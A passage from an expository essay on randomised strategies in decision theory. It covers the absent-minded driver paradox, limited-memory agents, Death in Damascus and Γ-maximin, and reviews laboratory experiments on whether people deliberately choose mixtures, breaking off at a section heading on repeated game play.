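The driver's formula shows why the Bayesian argument fails for him. In most problems, the expected payoff is a linear function of the probability used at any one decision point, so setting that probability to at least one of 0 and 1 does as well as any value in between. But the driver may use the same probability twice on one trip, which puts *p*² in the formula and places the maximum between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein include a proof, originally by Isbell in 1957, that some pure plan is at least as good as any behavioural strategy unless the agent can meet the same decision twice in one sequence of events without knowing it.

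### Changing plans at an intersection

Piccione and Rubinstein call the problem a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan as soon as he starts to carry it out.

Suppose first that he can't randomise and has decided to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting now seems to be worth 2 on average and continuing only 1. Yet his preferences haven't changed, and he has learned nothing since he left the bar, where he already knew he would reach an intersection. His new reasoning also undermines itself, because if he is the kind of driver who exits, he must be at the first intersection and so should continue.

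Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Under the best plan, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so he should think that he is at the first with probability 3/5. Suppose he could now choose a new value of *p* for this intersection and any later one. His expected payoff would be

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*).

The planned value of 2/3 gives him 1.6, but a value of 1/3 gives him 1.8. The only value he would not want to change on reaching an intersection is 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, which is less than the 2/3 plan is worth from there.

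Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the two stages differ but there is no inconsistency. They hold that a driver at one intersection can decide only what he does there. He should treat what he does at the other intersection as fixed, knowing he will continue there with probability 2/3.

Under these assumptions, exiting has an expected payoff of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues at the first intersection, he has a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of ending up at the motel, for an expected payoff of 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. Continuing therefore has an expected payoff of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

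Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accept these assumptions as plausible but not compulsory. They ask why a driver who changes his mind now shouldn't take this as evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They also point out that the driver may have no random device, and think the paradox is strongest when he doesn't.

Aumann and his colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, at least about what the driver controls. He remembers the plan he made in the bar, but he can't remember a revision, because then he would know that he had already passed an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein can reply that he doesn't need to remember the revision if the same reasoning would lead him to it again. That reply is weaker if the "driver" is an organisation with a different employee at each intersection, an interpretation they take from Isbell.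 If one employee disobeys her instructions, that doesn't change what her colleague does at the other intersection.

The reply also depends on the driver's belief that he is at the first intersection with probability 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein consider another way to calculate this probability, in which the driver takes the original probability of each possible trip and divides it equally among the intersections on that trip. This raises the probability to 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so even a driver who controls only his present act would want to change his plan. They object that this method can lead someone to accept a series of bets that loses money on average.

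The plan's value also changes oddly, from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an intersection, although the driver has learned nothing. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, explain this kind of change with a passenger in a car that exits at each of two identical intersections with probability 1/2. Before the trip, she thinks the car will pass both with probability 1/4. At an intersection, she puts the probability at 1/3. If someone offers her a $30 ticket that pays $100 when the car passes both, she should refuse it before the trip but buy it at an intersection.

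Her two decisions are consistent because they have different consequences. If she buys at intersections, she holds one ticket when the car exits early and two when it reaches the second intersection, where her chance of winning is better. Overall, she expects to gain $5. The driver's 8/5 is likewise an average over visits to intersections, so longer, more profitable trips count twice.

### Other limits on memory

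Simpler limits on memory than the driver's have the same effect. Kalai and Solan, in *Randomization and Simplification*, describe a town where the weather forever repeats a cycle of two rainy days and then one sunny day. Each morning the mayor decides whether to take an umbrella. If he could keep track of the cycle, he would be right every day. But he has only two states of mind, "umbrella" and "no umbrella", and can switch between them only in response to the day's weather.

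If he always takes the umbrella, he is right two days in three, and no deterministic rule with two states does better. Suppose instead that he returns to "umbrella" after every sunny day. When it rains while he is in that state, he switches to "no umbrella" with probability *p* and then stays there until the sun comes out. He is right on the first rainy day for certain, on the second with probability 1 − *p*, and on the sunny day with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². His average score is

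(2 + *p* − *p*²)/3,

which is highest at *p* = 1/2, where he is right three days in four. In one cycle out of four, he takes the umbrella on both rainy days and leaves it at home on the sunny one. No deterministic two-state rule can produce that pattern. The mayor differs from the driver in that his choices have no effect on what happens next, so the benefit of randomising doesn't come from influencing his future options.

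Icard gives an example about learning, based on work by Hellman and Cover around 1970. An agent watches repeated tosses of a coin and has to guess which of two equally likely kinds it is. One kind lands heads 99% of the time and the other 90%. An agent with unlimited memory would count the tails. An agent with only two memory states can at best start by guessing the first kind and switch permanently to the second the first time tails comes up. This rule is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but only 57% after 200. After 500 it is hardly better than chance, because even the first kind of coin has almost certainly landed tails by then.

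The agent does better if it has about a 3% chance of returning to its first guess each time it sees heads after switching. A long run of heads will then probably bring it back. With this rule, the agent is right about 77% of the time, however long the tosses continue.

The motorist can benefit in the same way if she meets 35 stop signs instead of one. In Icard's version, each stop causes more wear than the last, so that *K* stops cost 1.1 to the power *K*. Her best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through any three, at an expected cost of about 27.1. She can't follow this plan if she can't remember what she did at earlier signs. Always stopping costs her 28.1, and never stopping costs her at least 70. Driving through each sign with probability 1/10 has an expected cost of about 27.4, so she should randomise, although she should stop if there is only one sign.

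Some animals apparently cope with limited memory by acting at random. Icard reports an experiment by Machado (1993) in which pigeons pecked a left and a right key and earned more food the more evenly they produced all sequences of a given length. For single pecks the best strategy is to alternate, and for pairs it is to repeat left, left, right, right. The pigeons learned both. For sequences of three, the shortest perfect pattern is eight pecks long, and none of the pigeons found it. Nearly all came to peck in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin-tossing. Pecking at random keeps the sequences roughly balanced and requires no memory.

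Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) also describes a more general way the Bayesian argument can fail. Suppose the value of a method is its expected utility minus the cost of carrying it out. A random method may produce the same behaviour as a mixture of deterministic ones but cost less than they do on average, in which case it can be better than all of them. Whether this happens depends on the costs, which an observer of behaviour cannot see.

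### Death in Damascus

The Bayesian argument also assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on the agent's choice. This assumption plainly fails if an opponent will find out the agent's strategy before choosing, as Row feared. The disputed cases are those in which the opponent can only predict the agent.

In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller must decide whether to stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death is waiting in the city he predicted she would choose, and his prediction is very reliable. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, assigns −100 to meeting Death and 0 to avoiding him. Whichever city she chooses, her decision is evidence that Death is there, so the other city looks better.

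Neither of the traveller's pure acts is what Harper calls ratifiable, which is much the same as self-ratifying in Gibbard's sense. But if she has a fair coin, and Death can predict that she will toss it but not how it will land, tossing it gives her an expected payoff of −50 wherever he is waiting. Zollman, citing Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), points out that either pure act means certain death, while the coin gives her an even chance of survival. If staying would also let her visit her mother, which Harper values at 5, tossing a fair coin is still her safest strategy and guarantees her an expected payoff of −47.5.

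It is less clear that she should strictly prefer the coin. Suppose she thinks that Death is in Damascus with probability *b*, and holds *b* fixed while comparing her options. Staying is worth −100*b*, going is worth −100(1 − *b*), and the coin is worth −50, the average of the two. By the same Bayesian argument as before, the coin is never strictly best. It is strictly best only if she evaluates each option using the belief she would have if she chose it, which gives −100 for either city and −50 for the coin.

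Decision theorists call the first method causal and the second evidential. Harper favours a causal theory, so he can't say that the coin is better simply because it has the highest expected utility. He argues instead that only ratifiable options are candidates for rational choice. This gives the traveller a reason to toss the coin, but a different kind of reason from that of the absent-minded driver, whose plan has a higher expected payoff however it is calculated.

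Harper also discusses a problem of Reed Richter's that closely resembles the driver's, with two people in place of two intersections. Two partners each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if both choose B. Each is sure that the other will use the same strategy, but if they randomise, they do so independently. Choosing A for certain gives each of them 10. Choosing A with probability 0.924 gives each an expected 16.8, because they choose differently about 14% of the time and very rarely both choose B.

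Zollman points out that the traveller in Damascus wants Death to be uncertain about her act, but has no use for being uncertain about it herself. She would be at least as happy to go to Aleppo for certain if she could do so without Death foreseeing it. In Zollman's more everyday example, a judgemental host offers a guest a large biscuit and a small one. The host will think the guest greedy if she takes the large one and falsely modest if she takes the small one, but will approve if she tosses a coin. The guest therefore has a strict reason to toss the coin, or at least to let the host believe that she is following it.

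### Uncertain probabilities

Agents may also lack the definite probabilities that the Bayesian argument requires. In another of Zollman's examples, an academic is choosing between a short journey with a tight connection and a longer one with plenty of time to change planes. Her first flight is late 20% of the time in general and up to 70% of the time in bad weather. Bad weather is coming, but the airline is more reliable than most. She feels able to say only that the probability of a delay is between 20% and 70%.

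One rule for such cases is Γ-maximin, under which she chooses the option whose lowest expected utility, across the probabilities she considers possible, is highest. Suppose the short journey is worth 1 if the first flight is on time and 0 if it is late. The long journey is worth 0.2 if the flight is on time, because she will regret the wasted hours, and 0.8 if it is late, because she will be glad she was cautious.

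| | Expected utility if delay is 20% likely | Expected utility if delay is 70% likely | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short journey** | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Long journey** | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| **Fair coin** | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| **Short journey with probability 3/8** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

By this rule, tossing a fair coin is better than choosing either journey outright, and taking the short journey with probability 3/8 is best. The two journeys do badly in different circumstances, so mixing them raises the worst case. Randomising raises Row's security level for the same reason, but the academic has no opponent.

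Γ-maximin is controversial, partly because of what it implies about coins, but other departures from expected utility can also favour a mixture. In Lara Buchak's (2013) theory, an agent may give extra weight to the chance of good outcomes or bad ones. Zollman considers such an agent who enjoys risk and takes the square root of each probability of doing better than some level. She chooses between a gamble that pays −10 with probability 0.1 and 2 otherwise, and one that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −2 otherwise. The first gamble is worth about 1.4 to her and the second about 1.8, but a mixture of them in nearly equal proportions is worth about 2.4.

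### After the coin lands

Zollman raises an objection to any theory on which an agent strictly prefers a mixture to one of the acts in it. If the coin selects that act, she is worse off, by her own ranking, than before she looked. She would rather not have known the result, and she would like to toss the coin again. Wanda had no such regrets, because she was indifferent between Heads and Tails before she spun her wheel.

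The objection is damaging to Γ-maximin. If the academic asks a friend to toss a fair coin and book the journey it selects, her prospects are worth 0.46 to her. When her friend reports that it has selected the short journey, they fall to 0.30, and she wishes she had booked the long journey, which is worth 0.32. She cannot use Γ-maximin to defend sticking to the procedure she chose, because under Γ-maximin she should toss again, and if she applied it after every toss she would never book a ticket. Buchak's gambler has the same problem if her coin selects the first gamble, since she would have preferred the second.

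A parent who randomises to be fair, like the father who shops for Ann and Ben, seems better able to answer the objection. Zollman thinks it applies to such a parent too, because after the toss the disappointed child can ask for another one to make their chances equal again. The father can reasonably reply that he wanted to give each child an equal chance and has now done so. If he also wants the children to be treated equally after the toss, tossing a coin cannot achieve that.

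In Death in Damascus, the objection depends on whether Death can respond after the coin lands. If he has already chosen his city and could not foresee the result, the traveller still has an even chance of survival after she sees it, so she has no reason to toss again. If he can still read her mind and change his plans, she will want to toss again as soon as she sees the result.

The absent-minded driver is harder to classify. Zollman thinks this is perhaps the strongest case for randomising, because no pure plan gives the driver any chance of getting home. But he also thinks the general problem remains, since she may not want to carry out her plan at the intersection. In his version, where getting home is worth 3 instead of 4, the best plan is to turn with probability 1/4. A driver who follows it believes she is at the right turning with probability 3/7, so turning for certain is worth 9/7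 to her. Zollman says this is more than she expects from keeping to her plan.

That comparison is mistaken because the plan, though worth 9/8 before she sets out, is worth 9/7 at the turning, the same as turning for certain. Revising the plan would help her only if she could also change what she does at the other turning, and Aumann and colleagues deny that she can.

If they are right, the driver escapes Zollman's objection. In the bar, he strictly prefers his random plan to the plan of always exiting. But a toss that comes up "exit" settles only what he does at one intersection. Exiting there and continuing are each worth 8/5 to him, so the result of the toss doesn't make his prospects any worse. If they are wrong, he is dissatisfied before he tosses the coin, because he wants to change its bias. That is a problem about revising plans, and it would arise even if he never saw how the coin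 landed.

For a similar reason, the mayor has nothing to regret when he carries out his random rule, even though he strictly prefers it to any deterministic one. When it rains while he is in the "umbrella" state, he has just seen the first rainy day with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Whether or not he switches to "no umbrella", he can expect to be right once more before the cycle ends.

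### Strict preference and the realised act

In the Heads and Tails game, an observer could excuse the mismatch between Row's act and the modeller's mixture, because either act was as good as the mixture if Column played his equilibrium strategy. The observer can't excuse the absent-minded driver for following a pure plan in the same way, because a modeller who shares his limited memory and advises him in the bar strictly prefers continuing with probability 2/3. Compared with that plan, always continuing lowers his expected payoff by 1/3, and always exiting lowers it by 4/3.

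Yet an observer who watches one trip may be unable to detect either mistake:

| What the driver does | Probability under the best plan | Probability if he always continues | Probability if he always exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exits at the first intersection** | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Continues, then exits** | 2/9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Continues twice** | 4/9 | 1 | 0 |

If the observer accepts as rational any act to which the modeller gives positive probability, the driver who always exits will count as rational, although he has chosen the worst plan available.

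The middle row is more informative. If a driver can't tell the intersections apart, any pure plan has him do the same thing at each. So if he continues at the first and exits at the second, an observer who knows about his memory can infer that he randomised, or at least that he responded to something other than his plan. Row's single act can't support that inference. The driver's two acts still don't show that his probability of continuing was 2/3.

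The driver's strict preference is also only for a plan. If Aumann and colleagues are right, exiting and continuing at an intersection are equally good for a driver who will follow the plan at the other intersection, so a modeller who judged his acts one at a time would find no mistake in either. To identify the driver's mistake, the modeller needs a definition that applies to plans, which the observer can't see.

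For the academic, judging acts one at a time doesn't restore the excuse. A modeller who follows Γ-maximin chooses the short journey with probability 3/8 and strictly prefers this mixture to either journey, but the academic can take only one of them. If the observer requires her ticket to be as good as the modeller's choice, she fails even if she randomised exactly as the modeller recommended. If the observer excuses her because she chose the ticket by tossing a coin, the excuse depends on a toss that the ticket doesn't record.

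## Experiments in which people choose to randomise

An experimenter can offer a coin toss as one of the options and so observe the choice to randomise, which the academic's ticket did not show. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) credit the idea to the economist Mark Machina, who suggested in 1985 that people may give different answers to the same question because they prefer a mixture of the options, and not only because their tastes change or they make mistakes.

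### Offering the mixture

The simplest design lets a person choose option A, option B, or a coin toss between them. A finer-grained design lets her use a slider to set the probability of A anywhere from 0 to 100%. Economists call this range of mixtures a convex budget, by analogy with the budget line between two goods.

Experimenters can also ask the same question several times in a row and then pick one of the answers at random to carry out. Someone who answers A once and B twice has a 1/3 chance of getting A and a 2/3 chance of getting B. If she understands this rule, her answers amount to choosing that mixture.

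In each case the act includes more than Heads or Tails. If Row could hand in a setting for Wanda's wheel, the observer would see 1/3 and could compare it directly with the modeller's choice, so even the literal version of the modeller's definition would work.

Most choices are made without a randomising device such as a wheel. The experiments help interpret those choices only if people who choose a mixture when it is offered also produce that mixture by varying their choices when it is not. An observer could then measure the mixture in the laboratory and use it to interpret choices elsewhere. Economists disagree mainly about whether the laboratory measurement can be used this way.

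### What a taste for mixtures implies

According to the Bayesian argument, an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers the coin. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that a strict preference for the coin also violates betweenness, which is weaker than independence and says that a mixture of two options ranks no higher than the better one and no lower than the worse one. Such a preference therefore conflicts with expected utility and with several theories that economists devised to replace it.

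People who are unsure of their own tastes might violate betweenness for the same reason as the academic, who was unsure how likely a delay was. A tourist who doesn't know whether she would enjoy the mountains or the coast may, out of caution, prefer tossing a coin to choosing either one.

A preference is convex if a mixture of two options is always at least as good as the worse of them. "Convex" has a different meaning here than in the "convex way of valuing options" from the Bayesian argument. Expected utility preferences also satisfy this condition, so someone with convex preferences may have a taste for mixtures but need not.

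Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, show how to test for convexity using a finite set of choices, even if nobody offered the person a mixture. Consider three lotteries:

- **F** pays $10 for certain.
- **G** pays $30 or nothing, with equal probability.
- **H** pays $11 with probability 1/2, $31 with probability 1/4 and $1 with probability 1/4.

Suppose someone chooses F over H and also G over H. A fair coin toss between F and G would give her $10 with probability 1/2, $30 with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 1/4. H pays a dollar more than this in every case, so if she prefers more money to less, H is better than the coin toss. If her preference is convex, the coin toss is at least as good as the worse of F and G. H is then better than one of the lotteries she chose over it, which contradicts her choice.

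Quah and Tang's general test looks for a set of options with no possible worst member. If a person's choices show that every option in the set is strictly better than some mixture of the set, or than something at least as good as such a mixture, no convex preference fits those choices. They also give a quick procedure that needs at most one round of checking for each option revealed to be strictly better than something else.

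### How often people take the offer

Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) reported an experiment in which eighty people chose between pairs of lotteries. In the first part, each of ten pairs came up three times, with other questions in between, and a fourth time with the option of paying to toss a coin. In a later part, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, and the instructions warned people about the repetition. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the experiment in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*

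When the repetitions were scattered, 90% of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once, and 71% did so even when the repetitions came in a row. Twenty-nine percent paid for the coin at least once.

The 71% is the most informative of these figures, because someone who sees the same question again a moment later has had no time to forget her answer and little time to change her tastes. Participants also spent a long time on the first repetition and almost none on the later ones, as if they were carrying out a plan. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked them why they varied their answers, most of the replies suggested that they weren't sure what to choose.

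In *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) had 144 students use sliders to choose from 79 convex budgets, each running between two lotteries over prizes of $2, $10 and $30. All but eight students chose a mixture at least once, and mixtures made up 45% of all choices. Expected utility could account for only one student's choices.

If the utility of $2 is 0 and the utility of $30 is 1, an expected-utility maximiser mixes $10 for certain with a 30% chance of $30 (and otherwise $2) only if she is indifferent between them, so $10 must have a utility of 0.3. If she also mixes $10 with a 50% chance of $30, it must also have a utility of 0.5. In effect, 131 of the 144 students contradicted themselves in this way, which is why so few passed.

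In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had 84 students answer each question twenty times on one screen, knowing that only one of the twenty answers could pay. Some questions offered $15 for certain or a risky bet that paid $25 with a stated probability and $5 otherwise. Others offered two bets, one plainly better than the other, or involved games. They counted a student as mixing if she gave the same answer fewer than 18 times out of 20. 52% of the students mixed in all four kinds of question and 17% never mixed, so mixing seems to be a fairly stable trait.

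Agranov and colleagues tested whether people vary their answers only because being asked the same question twenty times makes them think the experimenter wants variety. They told 78 online participants, in bold red type, that choosing the same bet all twenty times would be doing the researchers a favour. These participants mixed as much as others who saw no such message.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, a German admissions system required applicants to submit several rankings of universities at once, and only one, drawn at random, would count. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that 14% of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings, although they had no strategic reason to do so.

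The overview also covers an experiment by Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher in which people could keep €7.50, share so that they and another person got €5 each, or toss a coin. About a third chose the coin. When the options were money and a mug, both for themselves, only 6% chose the coin. Some people who choose to randomise may therefore do so out of concern for others, like the father who shops for Ann and Ben.

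### Closeness to indifference

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes choose to randomise when an experimenter draws attention to the possibility, but they deny that this explains why people's choices vary when ordinary questions are repeated. They think people evaluate options with some error, and that these errors change the choice more often when the options are nearly equal in value.

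They begin with the 2017 data. Agranov and Ortoleva had divided their questions into "hard" ones, in which neither lottery was clearly better, and "easy" ones. Nearly all the variation occurred in the hard questions. They concluded that errors in choosing between close options could not explain the variation, because the difference in expected utility seemed to predict little once they accounted for this division.

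But in the hard pairs the lotteries' average payoffs differed by at most $7.25, and in the easy pairs by at least $15. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object, it seems correctly, that difficulty is then almost the same as closeness in value, so a statistical analysis that includes both measures can't separate their effects.

Their first experiment added 30 intermediate pairs to seven pairs reused from 2017. In Zurich, 103 students chose four times from each of the 37 pairs, with the repetitions scattered. On average, students varied their answers in 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the intermediate ones and about 1% of the easy ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also used 20 other pairs to estimate each student's utility function, and found that students chose more consistently when the expected utilities of the two options were further apart.

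People also chose to randomise more often when the options were closer in value. In a second experiment, 225 online participants could choose a free coin toss instead of either lottery. Halving all the prizes, which should bring the options closer in value, raised the use of the coin from 4.7% to 5.5% of choices. In a third experiment, 221 participants used the coin in 11.9% of choices when it was free and 5.9% when it cost ten pence, and three-quarters of them never paid for it.

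Alós-Ferrer and colleagues infer that being close to indifferent between options could lead people both to vary their answers and to choose mixtures. People make more errors when a decision is hard, and may also be more willing to let a coin decide. If so, a correlation between varied answers and chosen mixtures doesn't show that people vary their answers in order to mix.

This is a good objection to relying on the correlation, but closeness doesn't favour errors over deliberate mixing either. Suppose that A is better than B by an amount *d*, and that someone also likes randomising for its own sake. If she chooses A with probability *p*, she gets *dp* from the better option and a bonus of *kp*(1 − *p*) from randomising, where *k* measures how much she likes it. The total is highest when

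*p* = 1/2 + *d*/2*k*,

provided that *d* is smaller than *k*. She mixes evenly if the options are equally good, and less as *d* grows.

Suppose someone else wants only the better option but misjudges *d* by an error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −*k* and *k*. She chooses A whenever *d* plus the error is positive, which happens with probability (*k* + *d*)/2*k*, the same formula. An observer who saw each of them choose a thousand times at every value of *d* could not tell which one was mixing deliberately and which was making mistakes. Feldman and Rehbeck mention a more general result of this kind.

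Neither formula fits the answers to one of the pairs that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues took from a 2017 study, which offered a certain payoff of either 103 or 98. The difference in utility is small, so both formulas predict a lot of variation, but only four of the 103 students varied their answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for theories that add an error to the utility of each option. They prefer to add the error to a person's attitude to risk, because no attitude to risk makes 98 better than 103. Some theories of deliberate mixing also predict consistency here, because any mixture would be worse than taking the 103.

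### Chosen mixtures and repeated answers

A better test is whether people's repeated answers match the mixtures they choose when they can choose one directly. After the Zurich students had made their repeated choices, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed them the same 37 pairs again and had them choose one of five urns for each pair. Each urn held four balls, and the ball drawn decided which lottery they got. The chance of getting a given lottery could be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, the same proportions that four repeated answers can produce.

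The students chose an urn with both kinds of ball in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. The table shows how often they had earlier chosen the lottery with the higher average payoff in those cases:

| Chance of that lottery in the chosen urn | 0 times in 4 | Once | Twice | 3 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/4** | 34 | 23 | 28 | 25 | 26 |
| **1/2** | 28 | 49 | 45 | 62 | 153 |
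| **3/4** | 6 | 18 | 38 | 76 | 334 |

The repeated answers matched the urn in only 144 cases, or 15%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reject the hypothesis that people carry out their preferred mixtures by varying their answers.

Demanding an exact match is somewhat unfair, because someone who wants a probability of 1/2 and mentally tosses a coin before each answer will choose each lottery exactly twice in four repetitions only 3/8 of the time. But this can't explain the result. If everyone had randomised separately on each repetition with the probability in their urn, about 41% of cases would have matched, and only a quarter would have shown the same answer all four times, whereas 61% did.

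The table leaves out 352 of the 716 cases in which a student's repeated answers varied, because in those cases the student later chose an urn with only one kind of ball. So about half the time, people whose behaviour looked like a mixture turned down a free mixture of the same two lotteries. Some may have made up their minds in the meantime, but an observer who had inferred a taste for mixing from their first four answers would have been wrong about what they wanted later.

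Feldman and Rehbeck's results are more favourable to deliberate mixing. After the sliders, their students answered two of the questions three times in a row by choosing one lottery outright. The proportions in which they chose the lotteries correlated with their slider mixtures, at 0.42 and 0.33. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that this is mostly because many students chose the same lottery every time in both tasks, which isn't mixing. But the correlations that Feldman and Rehbeck calculated without the main group of these students were still positive, at 0.29 and 0.56.

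That only partly answers the objection, because students who were nearly indifferent would tend to mix in both tasks even if the variation in their repeated answers came from errors. Feldman and Rehbeck call their results suggestive, not conclusive.

Agranov and colleagues give other arguments against attributing the variation to errors or changing tastes. They find it implausible that someone's utilities change between identical questions only seconds apart, and most participants said they had randomised consciously. When people answered each question only once, they also mixed less than the proportions in their twenty answers would predict. If the same random process produced each answer, the number of repetitions shouldn't matter.

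On timing, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the brain may evaluate the options afresh each time, with new errors. They think people could answer later repetitions faster simply because the questions are familiar. Still, they call the results from questions repeated in a row convincing evidence of a preference for randomising when that option is explicit and salient. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that mistakes and changing tastes cause some of the variation in people's choices.

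Researchers still disagree about why choices vary when nobody has pointed out the repetition. In that case, the mismatch between urns and answers is strong evidence that deliberate mixing isn't the main cause, although it doesn't rule out that some people mix deliberately. In the third experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 31 people who had noticed the repetitions said they had not tried to be consistent. Twelve gave reasons such as changing their minds, and ten described something like hedging their bets. Someone who only saw them choose A and then B could not have told a change of mind from a hedge.

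### Mixing when one option is better every time

Even if an observer can see that someone chose a mixture, the choice may have been a mistake. Rubinstein (2002), in *Irrational diversification in multiple decision problems*, asked economics students to imagine five cards drawn from a deck of 100, of which 36 were green, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 brown. The students had to guess the colour of each card and would win a prize for each correct guess.

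Green is the best guess every time, and guessing it all five times gives 1.8 correct guesses on average. Yet only 42% of one class and 38% of another did so. About 30% of the students guessed green twice and each other colour once, which gives 1.36 correct guesses on average. These guesses roughly match the proportions in the deck, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

The students did better when Rubinstein described a similar problem as a practical task. He asked them to imagine being a detective with one camera who must decide each morning which of four gates to watch. Messengers used the gates in the same proportions as the colours in the deck, and 70% of the students chose the busiest gate every day. He also asked students to buy shirts for five men whose tastes they didn't know, and to estimate for themselves how many such men would prefer each of two colours. Only 8%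 bought the same colour for all five.

Rubinstein calls this diversification a systematic mistake. In his experience, students recognise the error once he explains the problem. He offered no money in most of these experiments, so the students may not have tried very hard.

Agranov and colleagues did pay their participants and found much the same. In one of their questions, the better bet paid $25 with probability 80% and the worse bet paid $25 with probability 20%. Both paid $5 otherwise. The people who mixed chose the better bet 15.5 times out of 20 on average, which lowered their chance of winning $25 from 80% to 66.5%. Across six such questions with different probabilities, 64% of the students mixed at least once. When other participants answered each question only once, over 90% chose the better bet.

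In the original experiment, each of the twenty answers had its own draw from a cage of numbered balls. People may have mixed because they mistakenly thought that, after several wins for the better bet, the worse one was due to win. Agranov and colleagues therefore ran a version with 84 new students in which all twenty answers depended on a single draw. Whichever bet won for one answer would win for all of them, so neither bet could be due to win. These students mixed just as much as those in the original experiment.

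The single draw also rules out the explanation that people choose the better bet, say, twelve times in twenty because they expect it to win that often. With one draw, it wins either all twenty times or never.

In another version, people gave their answers one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that could pay. If it was, the question ended, so people who were still answering knew that their earlier answers no longer mattered. The share of people who mixed when one bet was plainly better fell to 41%, and it stayed near that level when the same people went back to giving all twenty answers at once. Mixing between the risky bet and the certain $15 didn't fall significantly.

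Agranov and colleagues conclude that some people mix with a worse bet because they don't think through which answer will count, and that mixing between a risky and a safe option reflects a real preference. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain the 41%.

Whether the remaining mixers have consistent preferences depends on what the observer takes the options to be, as it did for the diner who changed her order. Suppose the options are overall chances of winning $25. By mixing, a person can get any chance between 20% and 80% in the 80% question, and any chance between 25% and 75% in the corresponding 75% question. If she picks 60% in the first, she ranks it above all the other chances, so she should also pick it in the second, where it is still available. In the comparisons where Agranov and colleagues could test this, people violated this requirement 82% of the time, so no ranking of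 the overall chances accounts for their choices.

The observer can instead suppose that people like randomising itself, as in the formula with *k*. A person may then choose different overall chances in the two questions without being inconsistent. One theory of this type predicts that people will choose a risky bet more often as its odds improve. Of the people who mixed between the risky bet and the certain $15, only 18% satisfied all 15 of the theory's predictions, but the group averaged fewer than three violations per person. Agranov and colleagues think the theory fits the data reasonably well but is unsatisfying, because its only explanation for mixing is that people like to mix.

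On a stricter test of consistency, only 14 of Feldman and Rehbeck's 144 students made choices that exactly fitted a ranking of lotteries in which better prizes are preferred. Still, all but three were more consistent than 95% of simulated people who set the slider at random.

Quah and Tang applied their own test to the urns that the Zurich students chose. The choices of 100 of the 103 students fitted some ranking that respects better prizes, and the same 100 students' choices also fitted a convex ranking of this kind. Requiring convexity excluded no further students, so passing this test is little evidence of a taste for mixtures. Only 20 students passed when the ranking also had to favour less risky lotteries, and 19 passed when it had to be convex as well.

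The modeller can't say whether a chosen mixture was rational without knowing what the person wanted. Choosing the worse bet now and then is the right strategy for someone who enjoys variety enough to give up some of her chance of winning $25, but a mistake for someone who wants only the money. The fall from 64% to 41% suggests that about a third of the people who mixed with a worse bet in the original experiment would have stopped if they had considered their answers one at a time, though their twenty answers alone would not have shown which people those were.

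## Long runs of play in laboratory games and professional sport

In most games, players cannot submit a mixture directly, as they could with the sliders and urns, so an observer sees only their acts. If someone plays the same game many times, an observer might estimate her mixture from how often she chooses each act, but only if she keeps to one strategy and the game does not change. Economists have examined long records of play from laboratories and professional sport, mostly to test whether people play equilibrium strategies.

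### Three tests of equilibrium play

Suppose Row and Column play the Heads and Tails game for 60 rounds. In equilibrium, each plays Heads with probability 1/3 in every round, whatever has happened before. An observer can check three consequences of this.

The simplest prediction is that Row should play Heads about 20 times in 60 plays. The standard deviation is √(60 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 3.7, so her total should fall between 13 and 27 about 96% of the time.

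The observer can also compare Row's earnings from each act. Since both acts are in the support of her equilibrium strategy, she should earn about 1/3 a round from each. This is mainly a test of Column, because Row's average earnings from each act depend on his mixture, not hers. If he plays Heads half the time, she earns 1 on average from Heads and 0 from Tails. Unequal earnings are therefore evidence that Column has departed from equilibrium. They also suggest that Row missed an opportunity if she kept playing the worse act.

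Finally, successive acts should be independent, so that earlier rounds do not help anyone predict the next one. A common test is to count runs, which are unbroken strings of the same act. If Row plays 20 Heads and 40 Tails in random order, she will produce about 28 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4. Too many runs mean she switches too often, and too few mean she repeats herself too often.

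A rational player can fail these tests, because they require both players to be in equilibrium, which is stricter than requiring one of them to be rational. If Row knows that Column plays Heads half the time, she should play Heads in every round, which puts her frequencies far from equilibrium.

### The player with a pattern

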